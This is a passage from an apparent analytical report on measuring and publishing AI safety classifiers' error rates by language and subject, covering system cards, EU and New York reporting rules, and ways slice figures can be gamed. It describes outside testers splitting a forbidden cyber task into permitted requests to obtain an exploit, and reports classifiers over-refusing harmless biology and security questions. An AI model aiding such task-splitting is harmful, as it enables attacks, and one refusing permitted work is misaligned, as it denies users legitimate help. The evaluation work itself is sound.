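A reader would conclude that the classifier blocks about one in six biology questions, even though it blocked every one in the test. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards smaller differences, which could lead to "overly optimistic conclusions about fairness".

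The danger is probably greater for safety classifiers than for the medical models in these studies. Error rates for groups of patients tend to cluster around an average, but a safety classifier may work well in most slices and fail almost completely in a few, as Fable 5 did. The average of the other slices is then a poor estimate of the error rate in a slice where the classifier has failed.

An evaluator can detect this by checking whether the data are plausible under the model. In a beta-binomial model with a mean of 5% and a weight of 100, the probability of 15 blocks out of 15 is about two in a quadrillion. The assumption that biology resembles the other subjects must be wrong, so the evaluator should report the raw rate.

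A better model allows for such failures from the start. Suppose we assume that 90% of slices follow the original pattern and the other 10% can have any error rate from 0% to 100%. The estimate is then 94% for 15 of 15 and 7.5% for 3 of 20, which is only slightly higher than before. The 10% is a guess, but the biology result would be almost the same with 1%.

These checks work only when the slice has enough data to show that the model is wrong. If a classifier blocks two of a slice's three questions, an evaluator can't tell whether it performs badly on that slice or the result is due to chance. Structured regression can similarly miss high error rates in particular combinations of attributes. In the earlier invented example, a classifier had an FPR of 9% for English programming and Hindi medicine and 1% for the other two combinations. A model with only separate effects for language and subject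 would estimate 5% for all four.

Any report that uses shrinkage should also give the raw counts and their exact confidence intervals. For missed harm, the upper end of the raw interval is a safer basis for decisions than the shrunken estimate, because attackers will look for slices where the classifier does unusually badly. The upper end may be alarmingly high when the test is small, but testing more prompts will usually lower it if the classifier is as good as the developer believes.

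### Choosing a remedy

An evaluator with a small slice can collect more items, merge it with others, publish an uncertain result or leave it out:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Oversample the slice | Adds real information | Costs money and expert time |
| Merge it with similar slices | Narrower interval | Can hide a slice that differs |
| Publish a wide interval | Shows what is known | Often inconclusive |
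| Suppress the result | Protects people in a tiny group | Hides possible failures |

Oversampling is usually the best choice. The evaluator decides how many test prompts to write, so a slice that is rare in real traffic can still have plenty. In the earlier example, 200 of a service's 110,000 harmless requests were medical questions in Hindi, so a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 18 of them. Reserving 300 places for that slice would barely affect the precision of the pooled rate, as long as the evaluator weights each slice by its true share of traffic.

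Telling an FPR of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 harmless prompts per slice, or about 258,000 for the 112 combinations of language and policy area described earlier. With 100 prompts per combination, a test would need only 11,200, but a combination with no blocked prompts could still have an FPR of about 3%. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination on a small number of prompts, then write many more for those that seem to have high error rates and those where an error would do the most damage.

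Merging slices makes sense when there is good reason to expect similar error rates, such as for two regional varieties with the same script and training data. Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators often put small groups into a catch-all category such as "other", even though they may have little in common. If the Fable 5 study had merged biology with mathematics, it would have reported a block rate of 50%, which is wrong for both subjects. The evaluator should decide what to merge before seeing the results, because a developer could otherwise merge slices to hide a gap.

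When evaluators can't collect more items, publishing the counts with a wide interval is better than publishing nothing. A result of 2 blocked questions out of 12 is nearly useless alone, but another evaluator can add it to their own results if both tested the same version of the classifier on similar prompts.

Leaving out a slice's error rate is justified mainly to protect privacy when the slice contains only a few real users. Some laws also let organisations leave out small groups. In either case, the report should name the slice if it can do so safely and say that the result was left out because the slice is small, so that readers don't assume no problem was found.

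## What developers publish and what regulators require

Developers run some safety tests in several languages and on many subjects, but often publish only the average. The EU requires large social media platforms to report the accuracy of their moderation software by language, and New York City requires employers to report hiring software's results by race and sex. The newer rules for frontier AI require much less detail about safeguards' errors.

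### Single-number reporting

Anthropic reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers increased refusals in production by 0.38 percentage points, and that a later version had a refusal rate of 0.05%. These figures are typical of the older style of reporting in that each covers all languages and subjects together.

OpenAI reported missed harm in a similar way for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks for users. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the model's training averted bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another, and a separate monitor scored 84% on a third.

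A harmful request gets through only if both layers fail, so these numbers don't give the FNR of the whole safeguard. If the model fails on 12% of harmful requests and the monitor on 16%, about 1.9% get through when the failures are independent, but 12% get through when the monitor misses every request that the model wrongly answers. Both layers may well fail more often in the same languages, so a developer shouldn't assume independence.

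Some newer documents still give single figures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't measure whether Astra also refuses more harmless security questions.

### The Claude Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. Its main safety test consists of single messages, some harmful and some harmless, across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic publishes one result for all 112 combinations of area and language:

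| | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, the model receives a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that covers how to handle sensitive requests. Without it, the FNR is 5.33% instead of 0.47%, about 11 times as high. A business that builds on the API therefore needs to look at the first column or write its own safety instructions.

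Anthropic ran this test without its production classifiers. The 0% over-refusal rate therefore reflects only the model's trained refusals, and is consistent with the many refusals LatchBio recorded when it tested the whole safeguard.

The pooled FNR also hides a weak subject. On the API, Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate is 1.67 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explains that most of this gap comes from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas have equal numbers of prompts, the gap for illegal substances must be more than

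$$\frac{1.67}{2} \times 16 \approx 13 \text{ percentage points}$$

Anthropic adds that it grades conservatively, and that many of the failing responses discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Some harm-reduction workers would call that a good answer. But a company that runs a service for drug users would still want the rate for that subject, which it would have to work out from a remark below the table.

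There is no similar remark about languages, so a reader can only calculate an upper bound from the average. If a slice makes up a share $w$ of the test and the pooled error rate is $r$, the slice's error rate can be at most $r/w$. The FNR on the API could therefore be as high as 37% for one language out of seven, and the FPR on Claude.ai as high as 38% for one of the 112 combinations. The true rates are probably much lower, but the published averages don't rule these out.

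The card doesn't state the number of prompts, though its margins of error give a clue. The margin for Fable 5.1 on the API is ±0.73 points. If this is an ordinary 95% margin for independent prompts, the number is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9467 \times 0.0533}{0.0073^2} \approx 3{,}600$$

The same calculation for Opus 5 gives roughly 50,000 prompts, so Anthropic either used far fewer prompts for the new model or calculated the margin differently. With 3,600 prompts, each combination would have only about 32, too few for a useful rate. Each language would have about 520, enough to measure an FNR of 5% to within about two percentage points, so Anthropic could probably publish a rate for each language from the data it already has.

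Child safety is the main exception to the pooling, as Anthropic reports both error rates for it separately. On the API, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Claude.ai, it responded harmlessly to 99.98% of harmful requests and refused 0.17% of harmless ones. These figures also combine all the tested languages.

Anthropic also reports results for longer conversations by type of harm, but it grades each type by its own rubric and warns against comparing scores across types. Its new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between results within a scenario, the 160 conversations would give about as precise an estimate as 57 independent ones.

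### Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers

The card's cybersecurity section does include the production classifiers. One test measures recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag (100% minus the FNR). Anthropic pools the harmful categories and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, so their measured FNR is at or close to zero.

A test on which a classifier makes no errors can't show which slice of the data it handles worst. Attacks by outsiders are more informative. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics. It got useful information on two of the dual-use topics and none of the harmful ones. The card gives these counts, so readers can calculate the upper ends of the 95% intervals, which are about 7% for dual-use topics and 3.6% for harmful ones.

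Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, exposed a problem that an error rate per request can't measure. Its testers found no universal jailbreak in over 6,500 requests. But in ten sessions they split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a bug or explaining a type of vulnerability. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, with help from a second, weaker model. The classifier could therefore have an FNR of zero, because it judged every request correctly under the policy, and still fail to prevent the harm.

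Anthropic tested over-blocking on samples of real traffic. It divided requests to find vulnerabilities into those that involve source code, which defenders usually have, and those that involve compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to target. Fable 5.1 is supposed to allow the first kind and block the second. Reporting the results for both kinds together is good practice because a classifier can't do well on both just by blocking more or fewer requests.

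Fable 5.1 blocked less of the source-code work than Fable 5 did. It also did slightly better than Opus 5 had at launch, though Anthropic thinks that difference is probably noise. The samples came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes flagged, and a language model graded them. If a probe misses a request for vulnerability research, perhaps because of the language the request is written in, that request probably won't be in the sample.

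A second sample came from cybersecurity traffic to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the sessions that involved only defensive work, such as patching known vulnerabilities or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Taking the sample from other models was sensible because security workers who gave up on Fable 5 after repeated blocks may still use Opus, so their requests can appear in the sample. But the result depends heavily on the grader. If it misclassified some offensive sessions as defensive, blocks that Anthropic intended would count as false positives.

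Anthropic charts these results by type of task, not by the user's language or profession. It has no corresponding section on the error rates of its biology classifiers, which outside testers found caused the most over-blocking.

### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both errors for biology. Converted from success rates, they are:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
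|---|---|---|
| Severe, answered unsafely | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use, answered unsafely | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign, refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

OpenAI describes the change in over-refusal as a slight regression. The increase is only 1.1 percentage points, but Astra now refuses twice as many harmless biology questions as its predecessor. At the start of the card, OpenAI writes that Astra handles unsafe requests better and avoids more unnecessary refusals, but the claim about refusals, which may be true on average, is not true for biology.

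The table covers only the model's own responses. OpenAI also runs a two-stage classifier system on every conversation, which restricts some dual-use work that the model isn't trained to refuse, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. A virologist may therefore be blocked much more often than the table shows. OpenAI reports the classifier system's performance separately, on a deliberately difficult mix of real and synthetic cases.

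OpenAI also reports on one user group, people under 18. It tests six subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, with its protections for teenagers switched on. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, also has an under-18 section. The tests mostly measure missed harm. Over-blocking also matters, partly because OpenAI applies the stricter rules to anyone it predicts to be under 18, which will include some adults.

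The Astra card also shows how results change for verified cybersecurity workers. OpenAI gives a limited set of organisations an access level called Daybreak Blue:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised attacks) | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Completion rates aren't error rates, because they don't separate refusals from tasks the model was unable to do. But both columns show the same model, so the safeguards must account for the gap of almost 90 points in the first row. Publishing results for both access levels lets unverified penetration testers see how little of their work the standard version will do.

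OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes safety metrics and an initial test in several languages, but both measure how the classifier performs as a chatbot. OpenAI advises against that use and tested it because anyone can download the model. The language scores therefore don't show how well the model recognises harmful requests in each language. By contrast, OpenAI's model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse includes a section on demographic performance (OpenAI, 2026).

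### Which layer a figure describes

Error rates measured with and without the production classifiers can lead to opposite conclusions. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test of screening evasion, presumably evasion of the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all the requests.

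Every version with the full production safeguards always refused these requests. A report on the combined safeguards would have shown no missed harm before or after the fix, even though the early version depended almost entirely on its classifiers. If those classifiers had performed poorly in one language, the model's training would have given users of that language little extra protection.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also said that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. An adjustment like this can increase over-blocking, so readers need the FPR from before and after it.

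These are the main published results side by side:

| Test | Slices reported | FPR | FNR | Sample size | Production classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | None | No, but 0.05% of all queries refused | No | One month of traffic | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, general safety | API and Claude.ai | 0%; 0.34% | 5.33%; 0.47% | Not stated | No |
| Fable 5.1, child safety | API and Claude.ai | 0%; 0.17% | 0.10%; 0.02% | Not stated | No |
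| Fable 5.1, harmful cyber requests | None | No | Close to 0% | Not in the text | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, defensive coding | One type of work | Chart | No | Not in the text | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's attacks | Harmful and dual-use | No | 0%; 2% | 100 each | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Severe, dual-use, benign | 2.2% | 0.2%; 3.0% | Not stated | No |

None of these rows gives both an FPR and an FNR for the complete safeguard on the same slice, though a user choosing a product would need both. None gives a rate for any individual language either.

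### The EU's rule on languages

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets a precedent for reporting by language. Article 15 requires online services that moderate content to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report these indicators twice a year for each official EU language. They must also report how many human moderators they have for each language, which could help explain a high error rate.

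The European Commission adopted standard templates for the reports in November 2024. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025 and publish it from early 2026. A common format makes platforms easier to compare only if they calculate their error rates the same way.

"Error rate" can mean several things. The classifier from the first section, which judged 9,800 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, has all of these:

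| Possible error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, out of all decisions | 118 / 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Harmless items blocked (FPR) | 98 / 9,800 | 1% |
| Harmful items let through (FNR) | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Mistaken blocks, out of all blocks | 98 / 278 | 35% |
| Blocks reversed on appeal, if half of the people wrongly blocked appeal and win | 49 / 278 | 18% |

A platform that publishes its overall error rate will look nearly perfect whenever most content is harmless. If 2% of content is harmful, a classifier that blocked nothing would be wrong only 2% of the time.

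The platform can produce the appeal figure easily because it already records appeals, but the figure could make the worst-served languages look good. If only 10% of the people wrongly blocked in some language appeal, perhaps because the form is badly translated, the rate falls to about 4% with no change in the classifier. Appeals also provide very little information about harmful posts that the classifier missed.

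The language rule covers only the EU's 24 official languages. Only two of the seven languages in Anthropic's main safety test, English and French, are on that list, and the rule wouldn't require figures for Arabic or Russian, which many EU residents speak. It also doesn't require separate figures for dialects or scripts within a language. It applies to platforms that distribute users' posts to the public, so it generally wouldn't cover private conversations with a chatbot. Still, it shows that a regulator can routinely ask for separate accuracy figures for 24 languages.

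### New York's 2% rule

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the main measure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

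The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Like the demographic parity measure in the study of moderation services, it compares outcomes rather than errors. A tool could select equal shares of two groups and still reject far more of the qualified candidates in one of them.

The city's rules let the auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate, so readers can still see that the group exists and calculate the ratio themselves.

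A percentage is a poor test of whether a slice is too small to measure. In a set of a million harmless requests, a slice of 19,000 falls below 2%, but a developer could measure an FPR of 1% in it to within about 0.14 percentage points. In a test of 500 requests, a slice of ten reaches the 2% limit and would have to stay in, although ten requests are far too few to estimate its FPR. A minimum number of items, or a maximum width for the confidence interval, would work better.

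The 2% limit also lets auditors leave out combinations of groups more often than single groups. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of applicants and half of them are women, the auditor has to include the group as a whole but can leave out the results for its women and its men, because each is 1.5% of applicants. Under the same rule for safety classifiers, a developer would have to include Hindi and medicine but could leave out medical questions in Hindi, which were 0.18% of harmless requests in the earlier example.

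### Rules for frontier AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it commit to assessing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to using safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks. They report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

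The code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, but it doesn't prescribe a false positive rate, a false negative rate or a breakdown by language. Developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only when the summaries are needed to deal with severe risks. They can also remove details that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office may therefore learn far more about error rates than the public does.

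California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

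The law also requires developers to list the languages a new model supports, but not to report how well the safeguards work in each one. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes only that Claude is multilingual and that output quality varies by language.

Both sets of rules are meant to prevent disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Blocking a medical student's revision questions falls far below that threshold, so neither regime gives developers much reason to report over-blocking. If a safeguard missed 12% of bioweapons requests in Thai, however, that would clearly matter to an assessment of catastrophic risk, even though neither text specifically requires the figure.

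Anthropic covers both regimes in one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. For cybersecurity, the framework sorts models into two tiers by how much they could help an attacker, and the tier helps determine which safeguards a model needs before release. This approach encourages careful measurement of dangerous capabilities, but gives much less guidance on how to measure a classifier's mistakes in different groups.

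### Developers' reasons for reporting little

Cost is an obvious reason, but it applies unevenly. A precise test of all 112 combinations would need 258,000 harmless prompts, but even then computing power wouldn't be the main obstacle. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor. If each of the 258,000 prompts took a minute on one chip, the test would use 4,300 hours, about 2% of that.

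Anthropic already has test results in seven languages, so publishing the rate for each alongside the average would take very little work. Writing and checking the prompts would take much more, especially in languages where few experts can judge a question about virology.

A better argument against reporting very small slices is that the results are noisy. Anthropic says the small difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on source-code work is probably noise, and OpenAI notes that Astra's apparent decline on hateful image requests isn't statistically significant. Both companies publish these results anyway, with the caveat. They could do the same for languages, giving the number of prompts and a confidence interval.

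Privacy limits what developers can learn from real conversations. Anthropic graded vulnerability-finding traffic with a privacy-preserving aggregation method, so outsiders can't check individual labels. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data, and it says that its new monitoring of AI agents therefore can't always provide a reason for stopping a conversation. These limits don't apply to test prompts that staff or volunteers write, which could supply most of the missing breakdowns by language.

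Security is the most serious reason for withholding miss rates, because a table of them would show attackers which language to try. OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains details that could help attackers. Anthropic made a related argument in its apology for Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It wrote that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means accepting more false positives.

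This argument is weaker for over-blocking, because anyone with an account can find out which harmless questions a safeguard blocks, as the pseudonymous tester of Fable 5 did.

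## How slice reporting can be gamed

Publishing error rates by slice gives developers a reason to lower them, but some ways of lowering a published rate do nothing for users, and some make the safeguard worse. Few require any intent to mislead. For example, an engineer might work only on the languages in the report because those are the ones with published error rates.

| Route | How it can happen honestly | Evidence for AI safeguards |
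|---|---|---|
| Improving only the reported slices | Engineers fix what they measure | Inferred from face analysis |
| Raising the threshold in one slice | As a response to complaints about over-blocking | Inferred |
| Making the better slices worse | Some fairness software does it automatically | Inferred from fairness research |
| Redefining errors | As a sincere change of policy | Two definitions documented, no misleading rate |
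| Merging or dropping slices | To save space, or because a slice is small | Merging documented |
| Searching over metrics, seeds and test sets | By testing many versions and keeping the best | Inferred |
| Training on the test's style | Training and test data share sources | Suspected in research classifiers |
| Losing the worst-served users | It needs no decision at all | Follows from arithmetic, size unmeasured |
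| Not reporting | Cost, privacy or security | Documented |

"Documented" here means that a published source shows the practice, whatever the developer's reasons were.

### Improving only the reported slices

Suppose a classifier blocks 5% of harmless requests in each of 20 equally common languages, and its developer reports on only five of them. If the developer lowers the rate to 1% in those five, the published average falls from 5% to 1%, but the average over all 20 languages falls only to 4%, because the rate in the other 15 is still 5%.

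The best evidence on whether companies behave this way comes from face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the products were wrong about 6% to 12% of the time, but they were wrong for 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

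The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public learned which products had failed. All three released new versions. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These are the gaps in error rate between the worst-served and best-served of four groups (darker and lighter women and men):

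| Company | In the first study? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites this as evidence that publishing results by group can prompt meaningful changes. That seems right for the three named companies, whose largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, although they might have made some of these improvements anyway. The figures for Amazon and Kairos are harder to interpret because nobody measured their products in 2017, so both may have been improving too.

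The comparison also can't show that companies neglect whatever a report leaves out. The first study didn't report on Amazon or Kairos at all, so neither company had reported slices to favor over others. Testing for neglect requires comparing audited and unaudited tasks within the same company.

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, came close to doing this. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities. By then, public audits had covered the gender products of Microsoft and Amazon, but nothing from Clarifai. These are the accuracy gaps between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points:

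| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on the one task the audits had covered, and very large gaps on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test.

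The age results are weaker evidence than they look. Microsoft's product classified gender correctly 99.94% of the time, which left almost no room for a gap, but it classified age correctly only 74% of the time. Nobody had measured the age gap before the audits, so it could already have been shrinking. Clarifai's smaller age gap isn't a success, because its overall accuracy on age was 55%, only slightly better than chance.

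The two follow-ups together indicate that publicity probably improved performance on the task it covered and did much less for other tasks. They don't show that companies shifted effort from other tasks to the audited one.

Gaps can also remain within an audited task, in slices the audit didn't report. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) describes a later test in which every face system guessed gender less accurately for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North. The 2018 study included African politicians, but it mainly grouped people by skin type and gender, so a company's system could score well in those groups and still guess gender poorly for women in South Asia or Latin America.

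Safety classifiers seem at least as exposed to this problem. A developer can add training data for one language without adding any for another, and the seven languages in Anthropic's main safety test are public.

### Raising the threshold in one slice

Suppose Hindi speakers complain about over-blocking. In a test with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful Hindi requests, the classifier blocks 200 of the harmless ones and lets 10 of the harmful ones through. The developer raises the threshold for Hindi until only 50 harmless requests trigger it. If the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, the result is:

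| | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 20% | 10% |
| New threshold | 5% | 32% |

A report that gives only the false positive rate (FPR) would show a 75% improvement, even though the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and now misses three times as many harmful requests.

Using a different threshold for each language can still be justified. A classifier might score every Hindi prompt 0.1 too high, for example because it associates the script with harmful content. Raising the Hindi threshold by 0.1 would then correct the scoring error and bring both error rates to their English levels. Readers need the FNR to tell whether a higher threshold has done this or has made protection in Hindi much weaker.

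*Gender Shades* raises a similar problem with face analysis. Vendors chose the threshold, which determined the error rates for each group, and customers could not choose a different tradeoff. Only IBM's product returned a confidence score.

No AI developer has said that it raised a threshold in one slice to improve a published figure, but readers often can't rule it out. For example, Anthropic announced 85% fewer biology fallbacks without giving a false negative rate.

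### Making the better slices worse

If a report gives only the gap between slices, a developer can shrink that gap by making the classifier worse for the better-served group. For example, a classifier with an FPR of 1% on 100,000 harmless English requests and 9% on 10,000 harmless Hindi requests mistakenly blocks 1,000 in English and 900 in Hindi. If the developer lowers the English threshold until its FPR is also 9%, the gap disappears, but total mistaken blocks rise from 1,900 to 9,900 and the Hindi FPR stays the same.

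Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. They stop when going further would cause too many false alarms, and part of the gap remains. They could close the rest by reclassifying some borderline white patients as low risk, but the system would then miss more cancers among white patients without helping anyone.

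This can happen without the developer intending it. Software that enforces fairness usually searches for the most accurate model whose results are nearly equal between groups. Changing the verdict on doubtful cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have doubtful cases, so the software tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in two popular toolkits, Microsoft's FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran FairLearn's introductory example with three fairness measures, using a more complex model than the guide suggests so that it could treat the groups differently. Each time, the software narrowed the gap partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. They also point out that the usual reporting hides this loss, because it replaces each group's rate with a single number for the difference between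 them.

The argument needs some adjustment for safety classifiers. Lowering the English threshold also catches more harmful requests, so a developer could defend it as caution. Raising the threshold to equalise missed harm lets more harmful English requests through, and its only benefit is that fewer harmless ones are blocked. There is no published case of a developer doing either to close a gap between languages.

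### Redefining errors

Suppose a classifier blocks 300 of 1,000 harmless requests. The developer then declares that it meant to block 250 of them, and takes those out of the calculation:

$$\frac{300}{1{,}000} = 30\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{300-250}{1{,}000-250} = \frac{50}{750} \approx 6.7\%$$

The classifier still blocks the same 300 requests. If the developer removes the 250 from the numerator but not the denominator, the rate falls even further, to 5%.

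Anthropic has used both kinds of definition. In its July 2026 description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it defined false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". In the September system card for Fable 5.1, it defined them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block".

The definitions differ most for harmless requests in a category Anthropic blocks on purpose. For example, the classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for such a search. Blocking an innocent search is a false positive under the July definition but not under the September one.

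This doesn't show that Anthropic used the newer definition to make a figure look better. Anthropic hasn't published an overall FPR for Fable 5.1's classifiers under either definition, and the same passage of the card says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. The newer definition also doesn't affect the chart of blocked defensive coding, because Anthropic says it doesn't intend to block any of that work. The definition would become a problem if Anthropic published one low FPR without saying how many harmless requests it blocked on purpose.

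There is a good argument for separating blocks that correctly apply the policy from blocks that are mistakes. If a classifier correctly applies a rule that is too strict, someone has to change the rule, because retraining the classifier to follow it more closely won't help. Engineers therefore need to know how many blocks are mistakes. A policy of blocking penetration testing may also be reasonable even though most penetration testers are honest, because the text of a request doesn't show whether the person has permission to attack the system.

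The blocked user, however, loses the same amount of work whether the block was deliberate or a mistake. Reporting the 250 deliberate blocks and the 50 mistakes separately would give both engineers and users what they need. The 250 blocks reflect a policy if the developer decided on them before the test, but if it wrote the rule after seeing the results, it may be relabelling its errors.

The false negative rate (FNR) can fall in the same way. Suppose a classifier lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer later decides to allow a type of request that accounts for 60 of those misses and none of the requests the classifier blocked. The FNR falls from 10% to 40/940, or 4.3%.

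In a small example, Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that one of them consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. That judgement seems fair, and Anthropic disclosed it, but a count of failures depends on the policy as well as the classifier.

### Merging and dropping slices

If a classifier blocks 40 of 100 harmless virology questions and 10 of 900 harmless anatomy questions, a developer can hide the 40% FPR for virology by reporting an FPR of 5% for "biology". Reporting virology and anatomy separately doesn't always solve the problem, because the failures may be concentrated in a combination of attributes, as in fairness gerrymandering. Merging slices is well documented for AI safeguards. Anthropic's main safety test combines 112 pairs of language and policy area, and Astroware groups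 its HaloGuard results by language family, though neither is evidence of bad intent.

A developer can also drop individual test items. After updating its face analysis software, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only the results where the software was more than 99% confident. This might be reasonable for customers who ignore less confident results, but it removes the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. (Raji and Buolamwini's own figures leave out faces that the software failed to detect, which could also flatter a product that often fails on darker skin.)

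The equivalent in tests of AI safeguards would be to exclude responses that the judge found unclear. If the judge often finds polite refusals in Farsi unclear, excluding them would lower the measured false positive rate for Farsi more than for English.

### Searching for a favourable result

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways of hiding unfairness in a classifier. One is to keep the same measure but add or remove attributes, such as gender or age, until the results look fair. The other is to keep the attributes and search for a measure that makes the classifier look fair.

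The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier judges 9,800 harmless and 200 harmful requests in each of two languages:

| Measure | English | Hindi | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.6% | 96.7% | Nearly equal |
| FPR | 1% | 3% | Three times worse in Hindi |
| FNR | 20% | 18% | Slightly better in Hindi |

All three rows are true, but a developer who publishes only the first or the last would give readers no reason to worry about Hindi. Meding and Hagendorff argue that existing protections against selective statistics can help with the first kind of fairness hacking, but that methods for preventing this second kind are still at an early stage.

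A developer can also search over models and test sets. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the difference between the shares of men and women who get a positive decision. They divided the data randomly into training and test sets in ten different ways and measured this difference each time:

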